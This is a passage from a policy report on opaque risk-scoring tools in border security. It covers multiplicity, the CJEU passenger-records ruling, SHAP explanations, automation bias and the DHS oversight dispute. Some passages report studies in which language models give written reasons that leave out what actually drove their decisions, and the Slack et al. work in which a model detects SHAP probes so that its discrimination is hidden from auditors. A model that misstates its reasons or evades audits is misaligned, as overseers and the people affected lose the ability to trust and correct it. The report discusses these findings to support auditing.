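A score is opaque when the people it affects, the officials who act on it or the bodies that oversee it cannot see the reasons for it. In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell traces opacity to deliberate secrecy by companies and states, readers' lack of technical knowledge, and the way machine-learning systems work at large scale. Identifying the cause matters because a remedy for one may not address the others.

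Secrecy can hide even a very simple tool. The points list in the earlier customs example would fit on a postcard, but an importer couldn't see it if the agency classified it. Governments usually cite security as the reason for secrecy, as the US Department of Homeland Security does for its passenger-vetting tool. Companies cite commercial reasons. The firm behind COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, treats its formula as a trade secret.

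Fully disclosing a language model would not help much, because neither an engineer nor a judge could interpret its individual weights. An agency that uses such a model chose to buy it instead of a simpler one, though it may describe the problem as a technical fact that it can do nothing about.

Untrained officers can misread a score even when the formula behind it is short and public. An officer who sees a score of 0.69 may think there is a 69% chance that the passenger is a smuggler, when the score is only a sum of points. A day's training and a clearer screen could correct that mistake.

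### Equal accuracy, different people

Suppose a tool rates each traveller from 0 to 1 on two factors, how unusual the route is and how unusual the payment is, and flags anyone whose weighted total reaches 0.6.

| | Route | Payment | Total if route counts 0.7 and payment 0.3 | Total if route counts 0.3 and payment 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69, flagged | 0.41, passed |
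| Traveller B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41, passed | 0.69, flagged |

Now suppose that 1,000 travellers look like A, another 1,000 look like B, and ten people in each group are smuggling. Either set of weights flags 1,000 people and catches ten smugglers. The two versions have the same error rates but flag entirely different people. If both factors count 0.5, everyone scores 0.55 and the tool flags nobody. An agency that compared the first two versions on accuracy alone would find them equal, but whoever chose between them would decide which 1,000 people officers question.

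Real data produce less extreme versions of this. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses records of American defendants whom COMPAS had scored. The researchers looked for models that were almost as accurate as the best one they could build. One that was only 1% less accurate differed from the best model in its predictions for more than 17% of the people, and the choice among such models affected the predictions for 44%. This is possible because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. If two models are each wrong about 100 people in 1,000, and the two groups don't overlap, the models disagree about 200 people.

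Models can also give the same yes-or-no answer in every case but different estimates of how great a risk someone poses. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models that sort everybody identically, although one gives a certain case a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. The difference would matter a great deal to a port that opened the highest-scoring containers first and ran out of time, but not to one that opened every flagged container.

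*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance made different predictions for the same patients. The disagreement affected some patients more than others, and it was smaller among models with greater capacity because they were more accurate. Disagreement is therefore partly a sign that the data or the model is not good enough. A border agency could train several equally good models and treat a flag as weak when they disagree about it. The study did not use security data, but customs records mostly cover the containers that officers chose to open, so they seem likely to leave at least as much room for disagreement.

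### Who should choose the weights

Some weights are estimates of fact, such as how strongly an odd route predicts smuggling. These should be estimated from data, and a minister who set them by instinct would probably make the tool worse. Other weights express what a government cares about, such as how much a month without water should count against ten deaths, and data can't settle them. Choosing between the two tied versions of the traveller tool is partly a judgement of this second kind, because the data could not break the tie.

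If officials do not make these choices, developers make them, often without noticing. A program that learns from past cases needs a setting for how bad each kind of mistake is, and a common default treats a missed smuggler and a wrongly flagged traveller as equally bad. With that default, the tool flags only people who are more likely than not to be smuggling, which at most airports would be almost nobody. If officials think missing one smuggler is as bad as stopping 50 harmless people, the tool should flag anyone whose chance of smuggling is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The figure of 50 is a political judgement about how much inconvenience the public should bear, and a developer has no special authority to make it.

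Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a similar argument about risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure risk, and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. In one of his examples, disabling one person for a year and disabling 365 people for a day both add up to 365 days of disability, but many people think the first is worse. A formula that only adds up days counts them as equally bad, which is a value judgement hidden in the calculation.

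Khlaaf and West mainly criticize AI companies' influence over military safety standards, so applying their argument to the weights in a scoring tool is an analogy. The analogy is close because changing a threshold can have the same effect as changing a weight. In the traveller example, a threshold of 0.4 would flag both A and B under either set of weights. The historical record also fits the principle imperfectly, since Starr himself recommended an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power, about 100 deaths a year per million people. But regulators could see his number and reject it, which they can't do with a number hidden in software.

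Most officials wouldn't know whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.4, and might approve whatever the developer proposed. They could judge results more easily. A developer could run several sets of weights on last year's cases and report, for example, that one set would have stopped 300 more students and found two more couriers. Officials could then choose between outcomes they understand and record their reasons.

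### The European ruling on self-learning systems

In its 2022 judgment on passenger records, *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weighting, without human intervention or review. A system that shifted weight from payment to route after a run of arrests, without human review, would break the rule even if its list of factors stayed the same.

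The Court gave two practical reasons. Human review of each match could become pointless if nobody can work out why the program produced it. The passenger might also lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Somebody who suspects that a match was discriminatory can hardly prove it in court without a reason for the match that people can understand.

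The ban's scope is debatable, as Verfassungsblog noted. On a narrow reading, analysts could train a model on past cases, have people review it, and then freeze it until the next review, because nothing would change without human involvement. A wider reading would also ban a frozen model with millions of weights, because the Court's reasons concern opacity and such a model is as hard to understand as one that keeps changing. Both readings would seem to allow a short list of weights that a program learned from data and a person then checked and approved.

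The judgment also requires analysts to write criteria that take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. A points system might subtract 20 points if a traveller's odd route has an innocent explanation, such as a cancelled connection. Analysts must also review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives.

While the authorities are still handling a case, the Court does not require them to show the passenger the criteria, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. A court reviewing the decision must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where there is a threat to state security. The data protection officer in each national unit also needs access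 to the criteria. The Court did not order governments to publish any of this information.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, objected that keeping self-learning systems away from the screening rules would not be enough, because the core problem is automated profiling itself. An analyst can write a discriminatory rule by hand. But a reviewer who can read a rule that flags cash payments at least knows what to test, and can ask which communities pay in cash.

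### Models with readable weights

The most direct remedy is to use a model that people can read. With a points list, an importer's lawyer can argue that 40 points for a weight mismatch is too many when the port's scales are unreliable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that governments should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards.

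Simple models are sometimes less accurate than complex ones, especially with images or long texts, but the difference can be small for data that fit in a table. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which can draw on 137 items. An agency that wants a complex model could reasonably be required to show how many more smugglers the model catches than a simple one would.

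Readable weights can also mislead. Suppose that passengers who pay in cash almost always book at the last minute, and vice versa. A program could give 40 points to cash and none to late booking, none to cash and 40 to late booking, or 20 to each, and all three versions would score nearly everyone the same. An official who saw the second version might announce that the tool ignores cash payments, even though nearly everyone who pays in cash would still get the 40 points. One person can check a list of ten factors, but someone reading a list of 400 could understand each entry without understanding how they combine.

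Some researchers hope to make large models readable as well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a language model so that a user can measure the effect of removing each piece of the input, see how much each of a set of concepts contributed to the output, and retrieve the training examples that the model treats as similar to it. For a customs file, the user might see that "odd route" contributed more than "new company". The researchers argue that standard training does not guarantee any of these abilities. No security agency appears to have published a test of such a model for risk scoring.

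### Explanations after the fact

An agency with an unreadable model can add a second program to explain individual scores. The best-known method is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from a baseline, such as the average traveller's score, and adds the facts about one passenger in every possible order. A fact's contribution is the average change in the score when that fact is added. Programs usually estimate this average because the number of possible orders becomes enormous when there are many facts.

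In a simple weighted sum, each factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the traveller's difference from the average. If the average traveller scores 0.5 on both factors, and route and payment have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, traveller A's route adds 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, and A's payment subtracts 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The score rises from 0.50 to 0.69, and an officer can see that the route caused the flag.

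The explanation changes with the baseline, though. Suppose the program compares A with the average *flagged* traveller, who scores 0.8 for route and 0.6 for payment, for a total of 0.74. The route now adds only 0.07, and the payment subtracts 0.12. Both sets of figures are correct, but an officer who doesn't know which comparison the program made could draw the wrong conclusion.

Different rules can also produce the same explanation. For example, a passenger who paid in cash and booked late might be compared with a baseline passenger who did neither and scores 0. Each of the rules below gives the first passenger a score of 1.

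| Rule | SHAP contribution of cash | SHAP contribution of late booking | Score if the passenger had paid by card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for doing both, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 point for doing either or both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half a point for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A passenger who read that cash contributed half of the score would probably assume that paying by card would have lowered it. Paying by card would have removed the whole score under the first rule and made no difference under the second. The method divides credit for a score among the factors behind it, but doesn't show what would have changed the score.

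A dishonest developer can also exploit SHAP. The method commonly runs the model on artificial cases that mix the features of different people, and some of these mixtures look unlike any real person. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built programs that detected such cases. The programs discriminated by race when scoring real people but used a harmless rule on the artificial cases, and SHAP's explanations often gave the harmless factor as the main reason. Few agencies will meet such a supplier, but an agency that relies on the explanation alone could not detect the deception.

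Even an honest explanation describes only one model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* points out that competing models that disagree about a person may lead to contradictory explanations for that person. SHAP is still useful to developers, who may find that a booking reference number is raising scores and remove it, but it is much weaker as a justification to the passenger.

### A language model's written reasons

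A language model can write out its reasons in plain English, but they are useful to an official only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what drove the answer. A model can write a persuasive paragraph about a passenger's route when it was the passenger's name that changed the result.

Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

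Ordinary facts about people, like planted hints, can influence a model's decision without appearing in its stated reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on job, loan and university applications. A separate model suggested features that might affect the decisions. The researchers produced two versions of each application that differed, as far as possible, only in one feature, and compared the decisions. They counted a feature as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

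In the loan test, adding one sentence about an applicant's religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model's reasoning described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An official who read only one of the explanations would have found it sensible.

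Most of the shifts that Arcuschin and colleagues reported were between about two and six percentage points. Shifts of this size matter because a 3.7-point shift across 100,000 applications changes a net 3,700 outcomes. In the hiring, loan and admissions tests, every unstated effect of gender favoured women, and every unstated effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Security scoring might well produce different effects. To check their method, the researchers instructed another model to apply hidden biases, and the method detected 34 out of 40. It can detect only influences that have been chosen for testing, and a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended feature. The researchers also stress that an unstated influence is not necessarily unfair.

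The models varied a good deal in how much they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning cited one feature related to race in 67.5% of ordinary cases, while GPT-4.1's cited it in 6%. Training a model to reason at length did not clearly increase disclosure. One reasoning model and a similar model without that training had the same number of unstated influences on loan decisions.

Immigration decisions are closer to the work of a border agency. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports experiments in which language models' interview answers emphasised that gender should not influence such decisions. When the models had to choose between applicants, however, they slightly favoured women. A model's statement about how decisions should be made therefore seems a poor guide to how it makes them.

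Asking a model directly for its weights has shown more promise. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 imaginary people, each choosing between two options of a particular type. One of them, Macbeth, chose between flats. The researchers gave each person random weights from −100 to +100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and showed the models 50 of that person's choices but never the weights. They then inferred the weights the models were using from further choices the models made, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

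The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Versions not trained on the choices scored close to zero, so the trained models were not guessing from common sense. The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for people whose weights had not appeared in those examples. Accuracy also improved for preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

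This is progress, but a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and even 0.74 leaves nearly half of it unexplained. An official could use such a report to decide what to investigate, but it would be a bad basis for telling a judge that nationality played no part in a flag. The experiment also covered choices with five clearly defined attributes, whereas a security file may contain pages of text. The models it tested date from 2024.

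Written reasoning does have some value. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, although they can still leave out key factors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, and that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An official might therefore put more trust in the steps of a long calculation of flood damage than in three sentences about why a passenger scored 7 out of 10, because the model could probably have produced that score without any reasoning.

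### Removing evidence and running the tool again

The two-version test in the loan study suggests a check that works on any tool without relying on its stated reasons. An auditor removes or changes one piece of evidence in a case, runs the tool again and compares the scores. Suppose a model gives a high likelihood, 14%, of an attack on the water supply, and its explanation cites a recent intrusion. If the likelihood is still 14% after the auditor deletes the intrusion report, the report did not matter in the way the explanation indicated. In a similar test, Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of AI agents from their panels, and the estimates became much worse.

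One case proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an auditor deletes the payment method from 1,000 passenger files, and the result changes from "flag" to "pass" in 60 files and from "pass" to "flag" in 20. Random variation alone would produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, and a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The payment method therefore raised the number of flags by 40 per 1,000 passengers, whatever reasons the model gave.

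An auditor can also start from the stated reasons. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factors identified as decisive in a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. An agency needs this test to catch stated reasons that had no effect, and it also needs to change factors the reasoning did not mention, to find any that affected the answer.

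With more runs, the auditor can estimate a full set of weights. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes testing language models with a method that labour economists use on human recruiters. The researchers vary each attribute of an invented candidate independently and work out from the model's scores how much each one counts. Trying every combination of ten yes-or-no facts takes 1,024 runs, which takes little computing.

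The deletion test can fail if two pieces of evidence point the same way. Under the rule that flags a passenger for either paying in cash or booking late, deleting either fact about a passenger who did both leaves the score at 1, and an auditor might conclude that neither matters. The auditor has to remove both together. Deletion can also make a file look suspicious in itself, as when a passenger has no nationality listed, so it is usually better to substitute another nationality. The result applies only to the version tested, so the agency has to repeat the work after every update.

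### Are human experts any easier to read?

Defenders of AI tools reply that nobody can see how an expert weighs evidence either. A customs officer with 20 years' experience may be unable to explain why a container looked wrong, and some psychologists have long argued that people mostly invent the reasons for their choices afterwards. The rules people use to combine scores on a risk register are often just as hard to see.

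Psychological evidence suggests that people can report how they make choices more accurately than this reply assumes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, and then to report how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a person's choices estimated the weights less accurately than that person did.

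In the human study, ordinary people chose homes and films and reported their weights straight afterwards. A security expert reconstructing a judgement about a cyber attack six months later may do much worse. Plunkett and colleagues, one of whom also led the human study, note that their trained models came close to the best human result. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it is no longer safe to assume that people can describe their own weights and models cannot.

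The reply is therefore partly right, and an agency is inconsistent if it demands perfect explanations from software but accepts an officer's hunch. Hidden weights are more serious in software, however, because a single model applies them to every passenger in the country. One officer's prejudice against a certain airport affects only the passengers that officer screens, and a colleague on the next shift may not share it. Software can still be easier to examine than a person, but only if the agency allows it. An auditor can run it on the same file a thousand times with one fact changed, while an officer would soon recognize the file.

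### Secrecy and evasion

Security agencies have a good argument against publishing how a tool weighs its evidence. If the customs office that opens containers scoring above 60 published its points list, a smuggler using a new company (30 points) and an odd route (20) would know that a total of 50 would not get the container opened. The smuggler would then only have to get the declared weight right.

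How much a smuggler gains from knowing a factor depends on how easily he can change it. He can easily pay by card instead of cash, so a published rule about cash would soon be useless. Avoiding the 30 points for a first-time shipper is harder, because he has to run a genuine trading business for months or corrupt somebody at an established one. Publishing that factor may even help the agency by making smuggling look harder. An agency can therefore publish the factors that are hard to fake and keep the others secret.

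Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because outsiders can learn something about a tool each time officers act on one of its flags. In 2002 Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how a terrorist group could defeat secret passenger profiling without knowing any of the system's weights. The group sends its members on several harmless flights, sees whom the airport picks for extra screening, and chooses its attackers only from those who were never picked. Random checks are a better defence against this than secrecy, because the group can't use past flights to predict who will be checked at random next time.

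The argument that secrecy prevents evasion is weakest for national risk registers. Publishing how a government weighs deaths against economic damage has no effect on a flood, and the Dutch government already publishes such weights. Terrorists could learn something from a list of targets the government considers vulnerable, but very little from how much the environment and the economy each count toward the final score.

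The argument also doesn't justify hiding weights from everybody. A smuggler gains nothing when a judge or a security-cleared auditor reads the points list. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on much the same distinction when it let authorities withhold criteria from passengers but not from the courts. An agency could tell the public which kinds of information it uses, give auditors the exact weights and thresholds, and publish weights once they are no longer in use.

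## Does a human reviewer keep control of the decision?

Human review offers little assurance unless the reviewer could realistically reach a different decision from the one the tool recommends. Agencies often respond to worries about hidden weights by saying that the tool only advises and a person decides. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes its Automated Targeting System this way, and the EU's passenger scheme also relies on human review.

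To keep control of the decision, a reviewer needs time. An officer who must clear 400 flags in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. She also needs information besides the tool's output. A score of 0.69 doesn't help her find a mistake, but the booking might show that the traveller took the "odd route" after a connection was cancelled.

The reviewer also needs real authority to disagree with the tool. If she releases a flagged passenger who turns out to be a smuggler, her supervisor will ask why, but perhaps nobody will ask about the harmless passengers she held. She needs to hear what happened to the passengers she held and those she released, or she can't learn when to trust the tool.

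Without these conditions, a reviewer is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. She may act on a wrong flag, or overlook a suspicious passenger because the tool didn't flag them.

### Experiments with military tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide within seven or ten seconds whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

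Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right half the time, so it would have agreed with their first answer in about half of those rounds. Participants therefore probably changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed with them.

Deferring to the AI was sometimes reasonable. In practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance, and people that unsure have good reason to listen to advice. Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers less often after AI advice (18%) than those who got none right (over 25%).

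Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after an AI's advice. They switched 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A survey can't establish that training has the same effect, but if it does, a short introduction to AI could make officers more trusting than no training would.

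*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public group.

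Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took part three years after the public did, and got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The estimates adjust for practice scores but not for every other difference between the groups. Participants in both experiments answered before they saw any advice, so neither experiment shows how an officer behaves when she sees the score from the start.

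### Professionals and biased advice

Many experiments on automation bias have used people with little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to do tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find the bias all used specialists on tasks that resembled their own work, and three other studies that used specialists in this way found only weak evidence of it.

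That is encouraging for trained officers, but a large study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is less so. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the system was biased, so human review did not prevent the discrimination.

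The reviewers may mostly have followed their own preferences instead of deferring to the machine. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the project, first reported that they had largely ignored the AI's advice. If each decision was a choice between two candidates, somebody who never read the advice would agree with it about half the time, so 55% would be a small effect. The reviewers' choices did nothing to correct the machine's bias, and in interviews they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving reviewers clearer guidance on when to override a system, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

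Reviewers do better when they have evidence of their own. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made their software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and other records to compare with the score. European passenger staff can similarly compare a name match with a date of birth, but would find it much harder to check a claim that somebody's travel pattern resembles a trafficker's.

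### When people ignore good advice

People can make fatal mistakes by relying too much on an automated system or by wrongly rejecting its output. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

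Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate the distrust. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so the rejections seem to include many cadets who kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed. The cadets' percentage is a share of 516 rounds. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect the AI to give advice in about 524 rounds and to disagree with the cadet in only about half of them.

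Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found better evidence of distrust in a series of forecasting experiments published in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Security reviewers see such mistakes constantly. If only one flag in 10,000 is right, as in the earlier example of a very accurate tool looking for terrorists, an officer who rejected every flag without looking would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000 but would miss the terrorist.

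### The dispute over American homeland-security tools

In the United States, the safeguards a tool must have also depend on whether human review works. Federal policy requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* found 46 active DHS uses that the policy presumed were high-impact but the department had decided were not. DHS argued that most of them only supported a decision.

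Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, gave the fullest account of this reasoning while he was the department's chief AI officer, under an earlier version of the policy. His main example was a network of surveillance towers along the border. Software in the towers detects whether a moving object is a person, and agents review every alert before anyone acts on it. He concluded that the software was not a principal basis for any decision affecting rights. He would have decided differently if it had predicted whether the person belonged to a smuggling group, or if alerts had dispatched agents without human review. He still told the border agency to adopt the extra precautions because of public interest in the towers.

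Just Security argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the main one, and that people's tendency to defer to machines weakens the protection that review offers. It adds that an officer who combines an AI output with other information from the Automated Targeting System may have no single principal basis for a decision, although the AI still affects the traveller. Hysen himself applied a broad reading to the Hurricane Score, which rates the risk of absconding. He classed it as affecting rights because it was one of many factors that informed officers' decisions.

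In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the towers' alerts determine where armed officers go. She adds that a reviewer can't "unsee" an output, which becomes part of the basis for what the reviewer does next. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

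Hysen's argument is strong for false alarms, because an agent who looks at the image can tell a deer from a person. But it fails for people the software misses, because the agent has no alert to review. Froude is right that the alerts steer the patrols, but that doesn't mean agents can't judge an image for themselves. To judge the tool's influence, it would help to consider what would have happened if it had given the opposite answer. The tool had little influence if an agent would have seen the person anyway, but if nobody would have gone to that stretch of desert, it largely determined who met a patrol, however carefully the agent checked the picture.

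The same test is useful for ELITE, a tool that the immigration agency ICE uses to find people's addresses. DHS states in its published inventory, reported by FedScoop, that the tool outputs only standardised address data and that these outputs are not a principal basis for decisions. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, cites a user guide, obtained by the news site 404 Media, that describes a map of potential deportation targets with a confidence score for each address. An officer can check one address against a file. But if a team chooses a neighbourhood because the map shows many targets there, the tool has influenced the operation before anyone reviews an individual case.

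Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal-investigation arm, makes a similar argument for some of its tools, with better grounds. Peter Hatch, an intelligence official there, said in FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* that anything used to build a case, including AI inputs and outputs, can come out in court. The unit therefore looks for tools that let investigators open the source documents and check each step. Investigators who expect questions from a defence lawyer have a strong reason to make these checks, which an agent deciding where to send a patrol usually lacks.

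A tool's risk class can also determine whether human review is required. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised DHS directive requires human oversight only for high-impact uses. The previous version also required it for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. DHS still forbids relying solely on AI for arrests and searches. For other uses, an agency could cite an officer's review as a reason for not classifying a tool as high-impact, and the directive would then no longer require that review.

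### Scoring before seeing the machine's answer

An agency can protect independent judgement by having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the tool's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first, using decisions about healthy meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so busy officers might well look for ways around them.

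At a desk, the officer would read the booking and record "stop" or "release" before seeing the score. This works poorly if she receives only flagged passengers, because she already knows the tool flagged them. The queue would have to include some unflagged passengers.

A panel scoring a national risk has no such difficulty. Each expert could submit a likelihood for the attack on the water supply before the organiser reveals the model's estimate. The organiser could also include the model's figure and reasons in the anonymous Delphi summary without labelling them as the model's, so that the experts judge the argument on its merits. The organiser should tell the experts in advance that one contributor is an AI system, and should keep their first estimates so that, if the panel moves from 3% to 12% after seeing the model's 14%, a minister can ask what changed their minds.

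### Ranges instead of single numbers

A range around a model's estimate shows a reviewer how much room there is to disagree with it. Suppose a model estimates a 6% likelihood for the water attack, with a plausible range of 2% to 15%. On the British scale, 6% scores 4, but the range also covers much of the band that scores 3. A panel that sees only the 6% might accept the score of 4 without discussion.

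Experiments suggest that telling people how uncertain a system is does not always improve their decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that showing an AI system's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to trust it, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. In the West Point experiment, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public. Cadets who trusted the label gained nothing from it, because the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

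A range can mislead in the same way. Lorenz and Fritz's model panels often gave ranges that were too narrow, so a scoring panel would need a record of how often a model's earlier ranges had contained the true value. An officer may find it hard to use a range around a risk score of 0.69 in 72 seconds. A note that the tool had no payment data for this passenger would probably help more.

### Reviewing cases the tool did not flag

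In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the danger of relying on alarms by having students do a simulated flying task. Students with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students who watched the instruments without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of mistake because its participants never had to notice something the AI had missed.

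Sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases gives them a reason to keep looking, but nearly all of those cases will be harmless, and people are bad at spotting rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They later found a similar effect among newly trained American airport screeners. Airports address this partly by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately telling screeners whether they caught them. A border agency could similarly add fake bookings to the cases its reviewers see, some flagged and some not.

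For a scenario panel, the equivalent of an unflagged case is a risk for which the model's score and the department's score agree. Both scores may be based on the same outdated report, so the panel should examine a random handful of these risks, even though an organiser short of time would naturally send it only the disagreements. The panel should also propose scenarios that neither the model nor the department has listed.

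### Recording reasons for agreement too

Many systems require a written reason only when an officer overrides the tool, so agreeing with it is the quickest way to get through cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Having to write a reason for each override adds that kind of effort.

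Asking officers for a short reason whether they agree with the score or override it makes the paperwork the same for both choices. In 2000 Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That experiment tested accountability in general, and a form on a screen may have less effect, particularly if officers learn to type "agree with score" out of habit. A better form would ask for the fact in the file that supports the decision. A supervisor could then read a random sample of agreements as closely as the overrides.

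Panels already write reasons for their scores, so the extra work would be small. For each risk, the record could show the experts' first estimate, the model's, the final one and the argument that decided it. If the panel moved towards the model on 40 risks and away from it on two, the model might have had better evidence, or the experts might have stopped resisting it. The written arguments would help to show which.

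None of these designs guarantees control, so an agency should measure how well its reviewers perform. Walter (2023) argued that governments should rely on human oversight only where evidence shows that it prevents harm in the case at hand. An agency could test this by adding wrong flags to the queue, each with enough evidence in the file to expose the mistake, and mixing in correct flags so that reviewers can't score well by rejecting everything. If reviewers accept 15 of 20 wrong flags, they may need more time or information, and the agency has little basis for citing their review as a safeguard.

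## What does the law require when the decision concerns national security?

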